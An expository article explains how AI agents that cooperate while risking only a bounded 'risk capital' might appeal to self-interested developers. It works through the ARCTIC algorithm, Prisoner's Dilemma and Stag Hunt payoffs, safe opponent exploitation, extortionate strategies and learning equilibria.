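# Cooperative AI agents that self-interested developers would choose to deploy

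## The argument and the game theory it rests on

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, for instance by buying, scheduling or negotiating. Its developer, as the term is used here, is whoever designs, chooses or deploys it and receives its payoff. When two companies' agents deal with each other, what each company gets depends on both agents, but it controls only its own. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how such dealings can go badly even when everyone would gain from cooperating. *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation* (Roman, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) suggests that if an agent cooperates with willing partners and can lose only a small, bounded amount to hostile ones, developers would want to deploy it out of self-interest, and if they all did, everyone would gain.

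### The agents' game and the developers' game

Suppose two delivery companies serve the same region. Every morning, each company's agent decides whether to carry some of the other company's parcels in its half-empty vans. If both agents do, both companies save money. But a company saves the most when the other carries its parcels and it carries none in return.

The morning decision is part of the base game, which the agents play. The developers' game took place months earlier, when each company chose an agent to deploy. A developer's payoff in that game is whatever its agent earns in the base game. The agent it chooses is a rule for deciding each day whether to "carry" or "refuse", depending on what the other side's rule does.

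Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents were still fairly rare but already traded assets worth millions of dollars. They also warned that some remedies for conflict between agents, such as requiring every agent to run the same learning algorithm or altering the agents' objectives, are unlikely to work when private, self-interested firms build the agents independently. An argument that relies only on self-interest would avoid that difficulty, if it holds.

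### Two payoff tables

Most of the reasoning relies on two small games. In both, each agent either cooperates or defects, and payoffs range from 0 to 1. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the agent choosing the row.

**Prisoner's Dilemma**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3/4, 3/4 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

**Stag Hunt**

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
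|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | 0, 3/4 |
| Defect | 3/4, 0 | 1/4, 1/4 |

The parcel arrangement is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It would be a Stag Hunt if the companies were instead planning a joint night run that pays only when both send a van. If only one company sends a van, the trip is wasted and the other company has the ordinary routes to itself.

A best reply is the strategy that earns the most against a given strategy of the other player. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the best reply to everything, since it earns 1 rather than 3/4 against a cooperator and 1/4 rather than 0 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium here. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes someone better off without making someone else worse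 off. Mutual defection is not Pareto optimal, because both players prefer mutual cooperation.

Cooperation is easier to achieve in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so each agent needs enough confidence that the other will cooperate. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, the expected payoff is q from cooperating and 1/4 + q/2 from defecting, so cooperating is better when q exceeds one half. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) notes that talking can help because an announcement of "stag" commits the announcer, whose best reply once the partner believes it is to keep to it. No announcement does this in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection still has the higher payoff whatever anyone has said.

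The security level is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the others do. It is 1/4 in both games, because defecting yields at least 1/4 against any opponent, while cooperating can yield 0. Roman and colleagues call the security level the minimax value, and Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, call it the security value or maximin value.

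An agent is ε-safe if, whatever the opponent does, its expected payoff falls short of the security level by at most ε (a small number). In a single round, an ε-safe agent can cooperate only rarely. An agent that cooperates with probability p has an expected payoff of (1 − p)/4 against a defector, which is p/4 below the security level, so it is ε-safe only if p is at most 4ε. If ε is 0.05, it can cooperate at most one time in five.

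### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

The delivery agents meet every morning, which changes their incentives because an agent can respond tomorrow to a refusal today. The standard example of a strategy that does this is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat agents cooperate in every round and earn 3/4 a round in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

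The stability of such a pair depends on how much the players value future rounds. *A Folk Theorem for Discounted Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives a simple condition. Let M be the most a player can gain by one deviation and m the loss in each later round once the others retaliate. A player gains nothing by deviating if the weight β on the next round, relative to the present one, is at least M/(M + m). In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defection against a cooperator gains 1/4, and each later round of mutual defection loses 1/2, so β must be at least 1/3. β can also be read as the chance that there will be another round. If the companies expect to deal again tomorrow with a probability above one in three, a company loses by betraying a partner who retaliates. Tit-for-tat gives the same threshold with these payoffs.

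This reasoning fails if the players know which round is last. Both defect in that round because nothing can punish them afterwards. That means cooperation in the second-to-last round can't be rewarded, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. Leyton-Brown and Wright, in *Game Theoretic Analysis*, conclude from this argument that defecting in every round is the only equilibrium, but add that the argument can be criticized on both empirical and theoretical grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in 1950, and the players did not defect in every round. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves, and that an indefinitely repeated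 game, by contrast, has cooperative equilibria.

The general result for indefinite repetition is the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. *Equilibria of Infinitely Repeated Games*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, sets out its two conditions on the players' payoffs. A combination of payoffs must be feasible, meaning a weighted average of the outcomes in the table, and it must give each player at least what that player could get if the others tried to minimize it (again 1/4 in both games). Roughly, any combination that meets both conditions is the average result of some equilibrium, provided the players are patient enough and can see soon enough how the others behave. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) is the classic treatment for players who discount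 the future.

The theorem supports cooperation, but it also creates a problem because it allows so many equilibria. Suppose one company's delivery agent carries parcels every morning and the other's carries them only every second morning. When both agents carry, each company gets 3/4. When only the first does, its company gets 0 and the other gets 1. The first company therefore averages 3/8 and the second 7/8. Since 3/8 is still above the first company's security level of 1/4, sufficiently patient agents can sustain this unequal deal as an equilibrium, just as they can sustain the equal one.

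### The argument in four steps

Roman and colleagues argue in the paper's conclusion that if an agent can cooperate and still stay approximately safe, each developer has a selfish reason to use it.

1. With a willing partner, the agent earns nearly the payoff of mutual cooperation.
2. Against any opponent at all, it falls short of the security level by at most ε.
3. A self-interested developer therefore prefers to deploy it.
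4. If all developers do so, welfare rises.

The paper supports the first two steps with a proof and a training method for repeated games. The last step is mostly implicit, but it is the paper's main motivation. According to the introduction, agents built to raise social welfare often do worse for their owners than selfish agents would, which gives owners a reason not to use them.

Tit-for-tat shows why the argument is attractive. An opponent can cost it 1/4 by defecting in the first round. To catch it cooperating again, the opponent must first cooperate while tit-for-tat defects, and that gives back more than the opponent took. So over a whole match, in either game, tit-for-tat never ends more than 1/4 below the security level. Spread over a hundred rounds, that is 0.0025 a round. (It matters which way one counts. Powers and Shoham measure ε as an average per round, whereas the proof by Roman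 and colleagues uses the total over the match.)

Now let two developers choose between tit-for-tat and an agent that always defects, for a hundred rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The average payoffs per round are these:

| | Rival deploys tit-for-tat | Rival deploys permanent defector |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy tit-for-tat | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.2475, 0.2575 |
| Deploy permanent defector | 0.2575, 0.2475 | 0.25, 0.25 |

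The agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their developers are in something much more like a Stag Hunt, because each developer does best by deploying the same kind of agent as its rival. Matching a tit-for-tat rival gains a developer far more than matching the other kind, so a developer who thinks there is even a one in 100 chance that the rival will deploy tit-for-tat expects to earn more by deploying it too. If developers' real choices looked like this table, the third step of the argument would be hard to dispute.

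The first two steps only guarantee the agent a minimum payoff, one with willing partners and another with everybody else. Whether a developer would prefer the agent depends on how it compares with the other agents the developer could deploy, against the rivals the developer expects to meet. Against a rival that cooperates unconditionally, a permanent defector earns 1 per round and tit-for-tat earns 3/4. Against tit-for-tat in a match of exactly one hundred rounds, an agent that cooperates 99 times and then defects averages 0.7525 per round, slightly more than tit-for-tat does. Roman and colleagues describe their solution as nearly optimal to deploy in fully adversarial or fully cooperative settings, but many of the settings a developer would worry about lie between the two.

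Powers and Shoham had earlier set three requirements for a learning algorithm in a repeated game: a payoff close to that of the best reply against a chosen class of opponents, a payoff close to the security level against anyone else, and a good payoff in self-play, meaning matches against copies of itself. The two guarantees in the 2021 argument do not include the best-reply requirement, which is the one that matters to a developer comparing agents.

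An agent can meet all three requirements and still be exploited. Powers and Shoham ran a tournament between their algorithm and ten others, including a "bully" that settles on the strategy that serves it best once the opponent adapts. Their algorithm always gave way to the bully. In their version of Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to yield, a player who yields to one who does not gets 1, and the other gets 4. The game's security level is also 1, so an agent can yield forever without breaking its safety guarantee. Bullies finished near the bottom when they played their own copies, but a developer who expects accommodating rivals still has a reason to deploy one.

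Self-play also matters to the fourth step, since an agent that every developer adopts will mostly interact with copies of itself. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats good results between copies as a guiding principle for any algorithm meant for many users. But the step also assumes that only the welfare of the players in the table counts, and the delivery companies' customers are not in it. If the two agents learned to stop undercutting each other's prices, both developers would gain and their customers would pay more. Dafoe and colleagues list exclusion and collusion among the possible harms of better cooperation, and Hammond and colleagues give the example of German petrol stations, where margins rose after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The fourth step holds only where the developers' gains from cooperation do not come from making other people worse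 off.

### Its place in cooperative AI, and what its authors left open

The 2021 paper came from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Some months earlier, Dafoe and colleagues had set out a programme for a field they named cooperative AI, which is research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. The Dafoe paper led to a $15 million foundation for such work, according to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The programme takes each party's preferences as given. In its terms, making an agent faithful to its own principal is a "vertical" problem, and cooperative AI deals mainly with the "horizontal" problem between principals who want different things.

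Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish the perspective of an individual, who wants an agent that does well among others, from that of a planner, who wants the whole population to do well and usually works through rules and institutions. Roman and colleagues try to achieve the planner's goal by designing an agent that does well for the individual. Their agent needs very little of the capabilities that Dafoe and colleagues list (understanding others, communication, commitment and institutions). It cannot send messages or sign contracts, and it adjusts its trust according to how much it has earned so far.

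This simple method is harder to apply in larger environments, as the paper acknowledges. It requires knowing the security level, which is the payoff an agent can guarantee itself, and a clear definition of cooperation. Both are easy to read off a two-by-two table. For the delivery companies, with changing loads, fuel prices and road closures, it is not obvious what payoff an agent could guarantee, or whether carrying six parcels out of ten counts as cooperation or defection.

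They also left open what happens when many styles of cooperation can succeed. Developers would then have to coordinate on one, or build agents that adapt to the techniques of others. One company might count parcels equally while the other, with a smaller fleet, counts them in proportion to its vans. Researchers differ in the same way. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) adopts much the same requirements as Powers and Shoham but seeks an egalitarian division in self-play, whereas earlier work maximised the sum of the rewards. Copies of either algorithm share a target, but this is not assured when the two designs are matched with each other.

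That leaves exploitative agents, which try to raise their own payoff at their partner's expense. The safety guarantee was designed for hostile opponents and does little here. An agent that accepts anything above its security level can get 3/8 from the lopsided parcel deal in every round, and the guarantee still holds. Roman and colleagues saw that this makes the problem of styles harder, since different ways of cooperating can give the two sides different payoffs. An agent offered 3/8 would have to work out whether its partner has a different idea of fairness or is simply taking more.

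## How a small accepted risk can buy lasting cooperation

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that accepts a risk of 0.01 can cooperate at most one time in 25. Over a long match it can cooperate much more often, because it can also risk whatever it has gained since the match began. Roman and colleagues took this idea from research on zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Researchers studying those games wanted agents that could profit from weak opponents without being easily exploited by strong ones.

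### Risking only what has been won

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each move at random a third of the time breaks even on average against anyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. Playing paper more often would beat that opponent, but a cleverer one could play rock only until the player favors paper, then switch to scissors.

*Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games* (McCracken and Bowling, 2004) introduced ε-safe strategies to limit the damage. Its algorithm keeps a model of the opponent and plays whichever ε-safe strategy does best against that model. After each round it raises ε if the agent did better than its security level and lowers ε if it did worse. It also adds a small allowance, which shrinks as the match goes on. McCracken and Bowling tried the algorithm on 24 programs from an international rock-paper-scissors competition. Fifteen scored significantly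 higher with the algorithm limiting their risks, and none scored significantly lower. But because the allowances add up, they could prove only that the average payoff reaches the security level in the long run.

Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, did without the allowance. They showed that an agent can risk what it has won in expectation and still keep its guarantee in a match of any length. The same two authors had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*. The rule works like a bank account:

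1. The account starts at zero.
2. Before each round, the agent works out which strategies could fall short of the security level by no more than the current balance, even in the worst case.
3. It plays the one that does best against its model of the opponent.
4. After the round, it adds its expected payoff to the balance and subtracts the security level.

The balance can never become negative, because the agent never chooses a strategy that could lose more than the current balance. If the account starts at zero, the balance after T rounds equals the total expected payoff minus T times the security level, so the total is at least T times the security level. If the account starts at ε instead, the total can fall at most ε below that amount.

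An agent has to calculate its balance from expected payoffs because actual payoffs include luck. For example, an agent that plays rock-paper-scissors at random might win three times in a row even though its opponent made no mistake. If it then risked those three points, it could expect to lose them to a good player. Similarly, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates with probability 0.04 against a defector must subtract 0.01 from its balance, whether or not it actually cooperated that time.

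A balance that starts at zero grows only if the opponent gives the agent a gift while the agent is playing safe. Ganzfried and Sandholm define a gift as an opponent's strategy that is not a best reply to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every strategy earns zero against random play, so under their rule the balance would stay at zero. The allowance in the earlier algorithm gave the agent a positive starting balance.

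The agent also has to observe enough to calculate its expected payoff. In a simple table game, it needs the payoffs and the opponent's moves. In poker, it also needs to see the opponent's cards after the hand, and even then it can't know how the opponent would have played in situations that never came up. Jeary and Turrini use a method that assumes the opponent would have played those situations perfectly, so it credits the account only with mistakes the agent has seen.

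They tested a version of the rule on a small poker game with six cards, in which the first player can expect to lose 0.061 a hand against perfect play. Against an opponent who played at random, a fixed equilibrium strategy won 0.141 a hand and the adaptive agent won 0.270. Another opponent played at random for 100 hands and then switched to a best reply for the remaining 900. The adaptive agent lost 0.035 a hand to it, slightly less than the fixed strategy's 0.041.

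An agent that sees only its own payoffs has a harder task. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) proved that in a game whose security level is zero, such an agent can keep its total expected loss to one unit and still win an amount proportional to the length of the match from a weak opponent. The proof requires a safe strategy that uses every action some of the time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the safe strategy is to defect every time, so the result does not apply. With the two payoff tables used here, the agent can avoid this problem because each of its four possible payoffs reveals what the other side did. A more basic problem is that the paper compares its agent with the best fixed strategy against the moves the opponent actually made, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma that strategy is always defection. An agent that does well by this measure has no reason to find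 out whether its cooperation would have changed the partner's moves.

*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes the safety result as one about repeated two-player zero-sum games, but the accounting involves only the agent's own payoffs, so it also works in games that are not zero-sum. In poker, the agent gains from its opponent's mistakes, and a good player makes few, so the balance grows slowly or not at all. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner can give the agent 0.75 by giving up only 0.25, and may do so willingly if it expects the same in return. The agent can therefore use its balance to bring about further gains. Roman and colleagues call this balance "risk capital" and treat cooperation as a way of investing it.

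### Beliefs that depend on one's own strategy

Ganzfried and Sandholm's agent plays the best safe reply to its model of the opponent. If that model treats the other side's behaviour as fixed, the best reply in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. To make cooperation worthwhile, Roman and colleagues use a policy-conditioned belief, which maps the agent's own strategy to the strategy it expects from the other side. They took the idea from work on "translucent" players, who suspect that others can detect an intended defection and punish it. But the two sides move at the same time, so one side's choice cannot cause the other's in that round, and Roman and colleagues present the beliefs as a mathematical convenience.

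The simplest example is the adversarial belief that the other side will do whatever hurts the agent most. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that means the other side will defect. The agent's best response is to defect too and get the security level of 1/4.

The paper's first three propositions concern small departures from safe play. Proposition 1 states that for any Nash equilibrium there is an ε-safe strategy within ε of the agent's equilibrium strategy. This holds when the equilibrium strategy is itself safe, as defection is, but not in general. In the Stag Hunt, cooperation is an equilibrium strategy, and for ε = 0.05, any strategy within ε of it cooperates at least 95 percent of the time. An agent that does so earns at most 0.0125 against a defector, which is far more than 0.05 below the security level. The rest of the construction does not rely on Proposition 1.

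Proposition 2 concerns a belief that differs from the adversarial one by at most ε in any predicted probability. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any strategy's expected payoff is at most ε higher under this belief than under the adversarial one. By Proposition 3, a best response to such a belief is ε-safe. Its expected payoff under the belief is at least the security level, since the imagined opponent is no more harmful than an adversary, and facing a real adversary instead lowers that payoff by at most ε.

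The cooperation-promoting belief gives the agent a reason to cooperate. The agent expects that if it cooperates with at least some threshold probability x, its partner will cooperate with a higher probability b⁺ in later rounds, and otherwise with a lower probability b⁻. This is much like believing that the partner plays tit-for-tat, except that the partner can see the probability with which the agent intended to cooperate, not just its actual move.

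Proposition 4 gives the condition under which cooperating is a best response to this belief. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, it reduces to

a/4 ≤ (3/4) × (b⁺ − b⁻) × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …)

where a is the probability that the agent cooperates now and γ is the weight on the next round. The left side is the cost of cooperating now, and the right side is the value of the partner's extra cooperation later. In their simulations γ is 0.9, so in a long match the sum of its powers is 9. If the partner would switch completely from defection to cooperation, the right side is 6.75 and the left side is never more than 0.25. Cooperation is then clearly worthwhile.

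The last step is to mix the two beliefs, with weight 1 − ε on facing an adversary and weight ε on facing a partner who rewards cooperation. By Proposition 3, a best response to this mixture is ε-safe. The condition for cooperating is the same as before, except that the right side is multiplied by ε, because the agent gives only that much weight to being rewarded.

### The ARCTIC algorithm

Roman and colleagues build these pieces into an algorithm named ARCTIC, after the initials of the paper's title. It works as follows:

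1. Set the threshold x, the security level and the partner's assumed responses (b⁺ = 1 and b⁻ = 0). Set the risk capital ε to zero.
2. Form the mixed belief, with weight 1 − ε on the adversary and ε on the cooperative partner.
3. Find the strategy with the highest expected payoff under that belief.
4. Play a move drawn from this strategy and observe the partner's move.
5. Add the strategy's expected payoff against that move to ε, subtract the security level, and reduce ε to 1 if it has gone above 1. Then return to step 2.

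The agent starts by defecting. Its capital grows when a partner cooperates, making it more willing to cooperate, and falls when a partner defects while the agent is cooperating. Unlike tit-for-tat, an agent with a lot of capital can overlook an occasional defection. Capital has an upper limit of 1, which four rounds of unreturned cooperation use up, so the agent is protected against a partner that turns hostile after a long period of cooperation.

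Roman and colleagues state that ARCTIC is safe because Ganzfried and Sandholm's method is safe, but the two methods use the balance differently. Ganzfried and Sandholm compare it directly with what the agent could lose in the next round. ARCTIC uses it as a weight in a belief about the rest of the match, over which total payoffs can vary by about ten units when γ is 0.9. A footnote to Proposition 3 does warn that the possible loss has to be multiplied by the range of payoffs. With x set to 1, the condition for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma holds once ε reaches 1/27, or about 0.037. An agent that started with 0.04 would cooperate outright in the first round and could lose 0.25, about six times what it held. The loss would still be limited as long as the agent responded to a negative balance by defecting until its partner had made up the difference. But to keep the exact guarantee,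 the agent must follow the stricter rule of never risking more than it holds.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma worked by hand

If the agent cooperates with probability a and its partner with probability b, the agent's expected payoff minus the security level is 0.75b − 0.25a. In the worst case, the partner never cooperates and the agent falls 0.25a below the security level. Under the stricter rule, an agent with capital ε can therefore cooperate with probability 4ε, up to a maximum of 1.

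Suppose the agent starts with 0.01 and always risks as much as it can. Its partner defects in the first round, then cooperates in each later round with the probability the agent used in the round before.

| Round | Capital before | Agent cooperates | Partner cooperates | Payoff minus security level | Capital after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.03 | 0.03 |
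| 2 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | +0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | +0.27 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | +0.73 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 | 1.06 |

The agent gets back three times what it risked in the previous round, so its capital triples every two rounds. It has enough capital to cooperate fully in round 6, and it always cooperates fully from round 8 onwards. Against a constant defector, it would lose 0.01 in round 0 and nothing after that, because it would have no capital left to risk.

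The cautious agent earns 3.55 over these ten rounds, whereas an agent that cooperated from the start would have earned 6.75 with the same partner. After that, the two earn the same. The difference of 3.2 is large for a ten-round match, but over a thousand rounds it averages about 0.003 a round.

In the Stag Hunt, capital grows more slowly at first because a partner's cooperation raises a defecting agent's payoff by only 0.5. The capital doubles every two rounds instead of tripling, so the agent doesn't have enough for full cooperation until round 10.

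### What Proposition 5 proves

Proposition 5 is the general version of this calculation. It compares an ε-safe agent with the best possible agent against a cooperation-promoting partner, in a match of T rounds, and states that

lost value ≥ (I/T) × V − dε × (Φᴵ⁺¹ − 1)/(Φ − 1)

Here V is the most that any agent could earn from this partner over the match, and I is the number of rounds before the ε-safe agent can cooperate fully and remain ε-safe. The first term is the cooperative value of those early rounds, and the second is what the agent gains during them. The constant d, which is 0.75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, measures how much the agent's payoff rises with its own cooperation in the previous round. Φ is the rate at which cooperation can grow from one round to the next. It depends on the ratio of d to the loss from being betrayed, which is 0.75/0.25 = 3 here and makes Φ about 2.30. (If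 the ratio were 1, Φ would be the golden ratio, hence the letter.) Starting from 0.01 and growing at this rate, the probability of cooperating reaches 1 in six rounds, so I is 6.

The inequality sets a minimum on what a safe agent has to give up. If the agent's expected payoff in each round is exactly the security level plus d times its previous probability of cooperating, then some ε-safe agent loses no more than this minimum. The minimum stops growing once the match is long enough, so the loss per round becomes negligible. For this reason, Roman and colleagues describe their solution as nearly optimal.

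The Prisoner's Dilemma does not meet that condition. The agent's payoff above the security level is 0.75 times its previous probability of cooperating, minus 0.25 times its present one. The assumed payoff leaves out the second term, which is what the agent loses by cooperating now. It is still a correct upper limit, but an agent that planned by it would risk the same capital more than once. In the example above, the paper's formula allows cooperation probabilities of 0.04, 0.04, 0.16, 0.28, 0.76 and then 1. In round 1 the agent would risk another 0.01 after its capital had run out. Against a constant defector it would then have lost 0.02, although it was supposed to lose at most 0.01.

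The proof also mistakenly sets the first probability of cooperating to ε. Its own formula gives ε divided by the loss from being betrayed, which is 0.04 in the example rather than 0.01. The limits it derives for the early rounds are therefore too low, and the agent in the table exceeds them in rounds 0, 2 and 4 even though it is 0.01-safe.

For a long match with ε at 0.01, the proposition's lower bound on the loss is about 2.5. The agent in the table loses 3.2. No agent with the same guarantee could lose less to this partner, because at every point the agent in the table has already cooperated as much in total as the guarantee permits. The smallest achievable loss in this game is therefore slightly above the bound.

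These corrections do not change the more important conclusion that the delay grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Because capital triples every two rounds, an agent that starts with 0.0001 instead of 0.01 first cooperates fully in round 16 instead of round 6.

### Getting cooperation started

In the worked example, each side can see the probability with which the other cooperated. Real agents usually see only each other's moves, which makes a large difference at the start. In round 1 the partner cooperates with probability 0.04. If it does, the agent's capital jumps to 0.75 and cooperation follows almost at once. Otherwise the agent has no capital left, so it defects, its partner copies it, and neither ever cooperates again. The average capital after round 1 is still 0.03, as in the table, but 96 out of 100 such matches end in permanent defection.

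Spreading the risk over more rounds would not help. Against a partner that has always defected, an agent with capital ε can make at most 4ε cooperative moves on average, because each one loses it 0.25. If the partner is waiting to see a cooperative move, the chance that it ever sees one is at most 4ε. To be sure of making one cooperative move, the agent needs a starting capital of 0.25, the same amount that tit-for-tat risks in its first round. This is still a small risk to take for lasting cooperation, but the tiny investments in the table are enough only if both sides can see each other's probabilities.

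Cooperation is much easier to start if the partner cooperates first. Against tit-for-tat, an agent with no capital gains 0.75 in the first round and can cooperate from the second round on.

Two copies of the same cautious agent don't have this advantage. If both start with zero capital and neither makes mistakes, each defects and earns exactly 1/4, so neither gains any capital and they never begin to cooperate. If they can see each other's probabilities, a starting capital of 0.01 on just one side is enough for full cooperation by round 5. In the simulations by Roman and colleagues, 5 percent of actions were random, which got cooperation started because an accidental act of cooperation gives the other side up to 0.75 to invest. They also suggest giving the agents some capital at the outset, and the trained agents they tested cooperated more with their own copies when they started with some.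 The argument from self-interest ends with every developer deploying such an agent. If they all deployed the version that starts with no capital, in a setting without random actions, they would all get the payoffs of mutual defection.

### What the agent has to know

The account works properly only if the agent subtracts an accurate security level. Suppose the agent believes the level is 0.20 when it is really 0.25. Each round of mutual defection then looks like a gain of 0.05, which the agent invests in cooperation. Against an opponent that always defects, it would cooperate 20 percent of the time forever, losing 0.05 in every round. If it instead believes the level is 0.30, mutual defection looks like a loss, and the agent gradually loses any capital it starts with.

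For larger games, even poker researchers can often only approximate the security level. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a related paper, uses only games that a solver can handle, so that it can compute its safety certificate exactly over the whole game tree. Jeary and Turrini instead replace the security level with the worst payoff the agent's own fallback strategy could receive. This always gives a guarantee, but sometimes a weak one. In a poker game with four bet sizes, perfect play loses at most 0.056 a hand, but a fallback strategy designed for a single bet size can lose 0.297, which then becomes the reference level. Calculating this worst case may be no easier than finding the security level itself.

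The agent also needs to recognise cooperation. For settings where no action is labelled "cooperate", Roman and colleagues propose counting the rounds in which the agent's reward was above the security level. By this measure, a partner that leaves the agent slightly more than 1/4 in every round counts as fully cooperative, even if it keeps nearly all the gains for itself.

### A partner that takes more than its share

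In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012), William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player can use this kind of generosity to its own advantage. A player using what they called an extortionate strategy can ensure that its gain above the payoff of mutual defection is a fixed multiple of the other player's gain.

With the payoffs used here, a very simple rule achieves a factor of 3. The extortionist cooperates with probability 0.6 if the other player cooperated in the previous round, and otherwise defects. If the other player cooperates in a fraction c of all rounds, the extortionist cooperates in 0.6c of them over a long match. The other player then averages 0.25 + 0.2c a round and the extortionist 0.25 + 0.6c, so whatever c is, the extortionist gains three times as much over the 0.25 that each would earn if both always defected.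 The other player still does best by cooperating all the time, since its payoff rises with c. It then earns 0.45 a round, and the extortionist earns 0.85.

An agent that manages risk capital will end up in this position. Each cooperative round takes 0.25 from its capital and returns 0.45 on average, so its capital keeps growing. If it starts with 0.01 and both sides can see each other's probabilities, it first cooperates fully in round 12, six rounds later than with the fair partner in the table. After that it gains 0.2 per round above the security level, and its capital balance gives it no reason to stop cooperating.

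The capital grows with any partner that returns more than a third of the agent's cooperation. If the partner returns just over a third, the agent earns barely more than 0.25 while the partner earns about 0.92. Raising the reference level from 1/4 to a fair share of 3/4 would expose this problem, but the safety guarantee would be lost, because 1/4 is by definition the most that any agent can secure for itself. To resist extortion, the agent needs a separate rule for dividing the gains and responding when a partner takes too much. Some learning algorithms deter exploitation this way, but ARCTIC does not.

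This changes what a self-interested developer would choose. Suppose two developers can each deploy either a risk-capital agent with enough capital to get started or the extortionist. Two extortionists soon stop cooperating, because each returns only part of what it receives and neither cooperates again once both have defected. The long-run payoffs per round are these:

| | Rival deploys risk-capital agent | Rival deploys extortionist |
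|---|---|---|
| Deploy risk-capital agent | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.45, 0.85 |
| Deploy extortionist | 0.85, 0.45 | 0.25, 0.25 |

When the only alternative to the cautious cooperator was an agent that always defects, each developer did best by matching its rival. When the alternative is an extortionist, each does best by deploying the agent its rival doesn't, so the developers are playing Chicken. Against a rival's extortionist, a developer gets 0.45 by deploying the cautious cooperator and 0.25 by deploying an extortionist. But a developer who expects its rival to deploy the cautious cooperator does better with the extortionist.

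## Proofs about developers' choice of learning algorithms

Cooperation lasts in the developers' game only if the cooperative agent is a best reply to the agents that other developers deploy. In *Efficient learning equilibrium*, Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004) applied this requirement to learning algorithms. They saw no reason to expect separate designers to give their agents the same algorithm, so they treated the choice of algorithm as a move in a game.

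### Learning algorithms in equilibrium

In their model, two agents repeatedly play a game in which each has k actions. The agents don't know the payoffs at first, but after each round each agent sees both moves and both payoffs. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if neither developer could raise its agent's long-run average payoff by switching alone. This must hold for every payoff table the agents might face, so a pair that is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken doesn't qualify.

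An efficient learning equilibrium also has to work quickly. For any small ε and δ, there must be a number of rounds T, no larger than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and k, after which two things are true:

- Each agent averages at least what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the single-round game, minus ε.
- An agent that departed from its algorithm T or more rounds ago has raised its average payoff by at most ε, except with probability δ.

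Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such an equilibrium exists by constructing one:

1. The first agent plays each of its actions k times in a row while the second cycles through its own. After k² rounds they have tried every pair of actions and know the whole table.
2. Both compute a Nash equilibrium of the table and play it from then on. If there are several, a shared rule picks one.
3. If either agent departs from this plan, the other stops pursuing its own payoff and tries to minimize the deviator's.

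The third step is the hard one to prove, because an agent may deviate before the other knows the table. The punisher starts by assuming that the deviator would get nothing from any pair of actions the two agents have not yet tried. It plays the best punishment under that assumption and corrects the table whenever they play a new pair. In any long enough stretch of play, either the punishment works about as well as the punisher expected or the punisher learns a new entry, which can happen at most k² times. The deviator's average payoff is therefore soon little more than its security level.

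In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, exploration takes four rounds and earns each agent a total of 2. Both agents then defect forever, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. The basic construction is stable, but it does not produce cooperation in this game, where cooperation is hardest.

### Aiming for the largest total

Brafman and Tennenholtz also give a version that aims for the largest total payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from mutual cooperation. Neither agent gains by defecting, because the other would then punish it by holding its payoff to 1/4 a round, instead of the 3/4 it gets when both cooperate.

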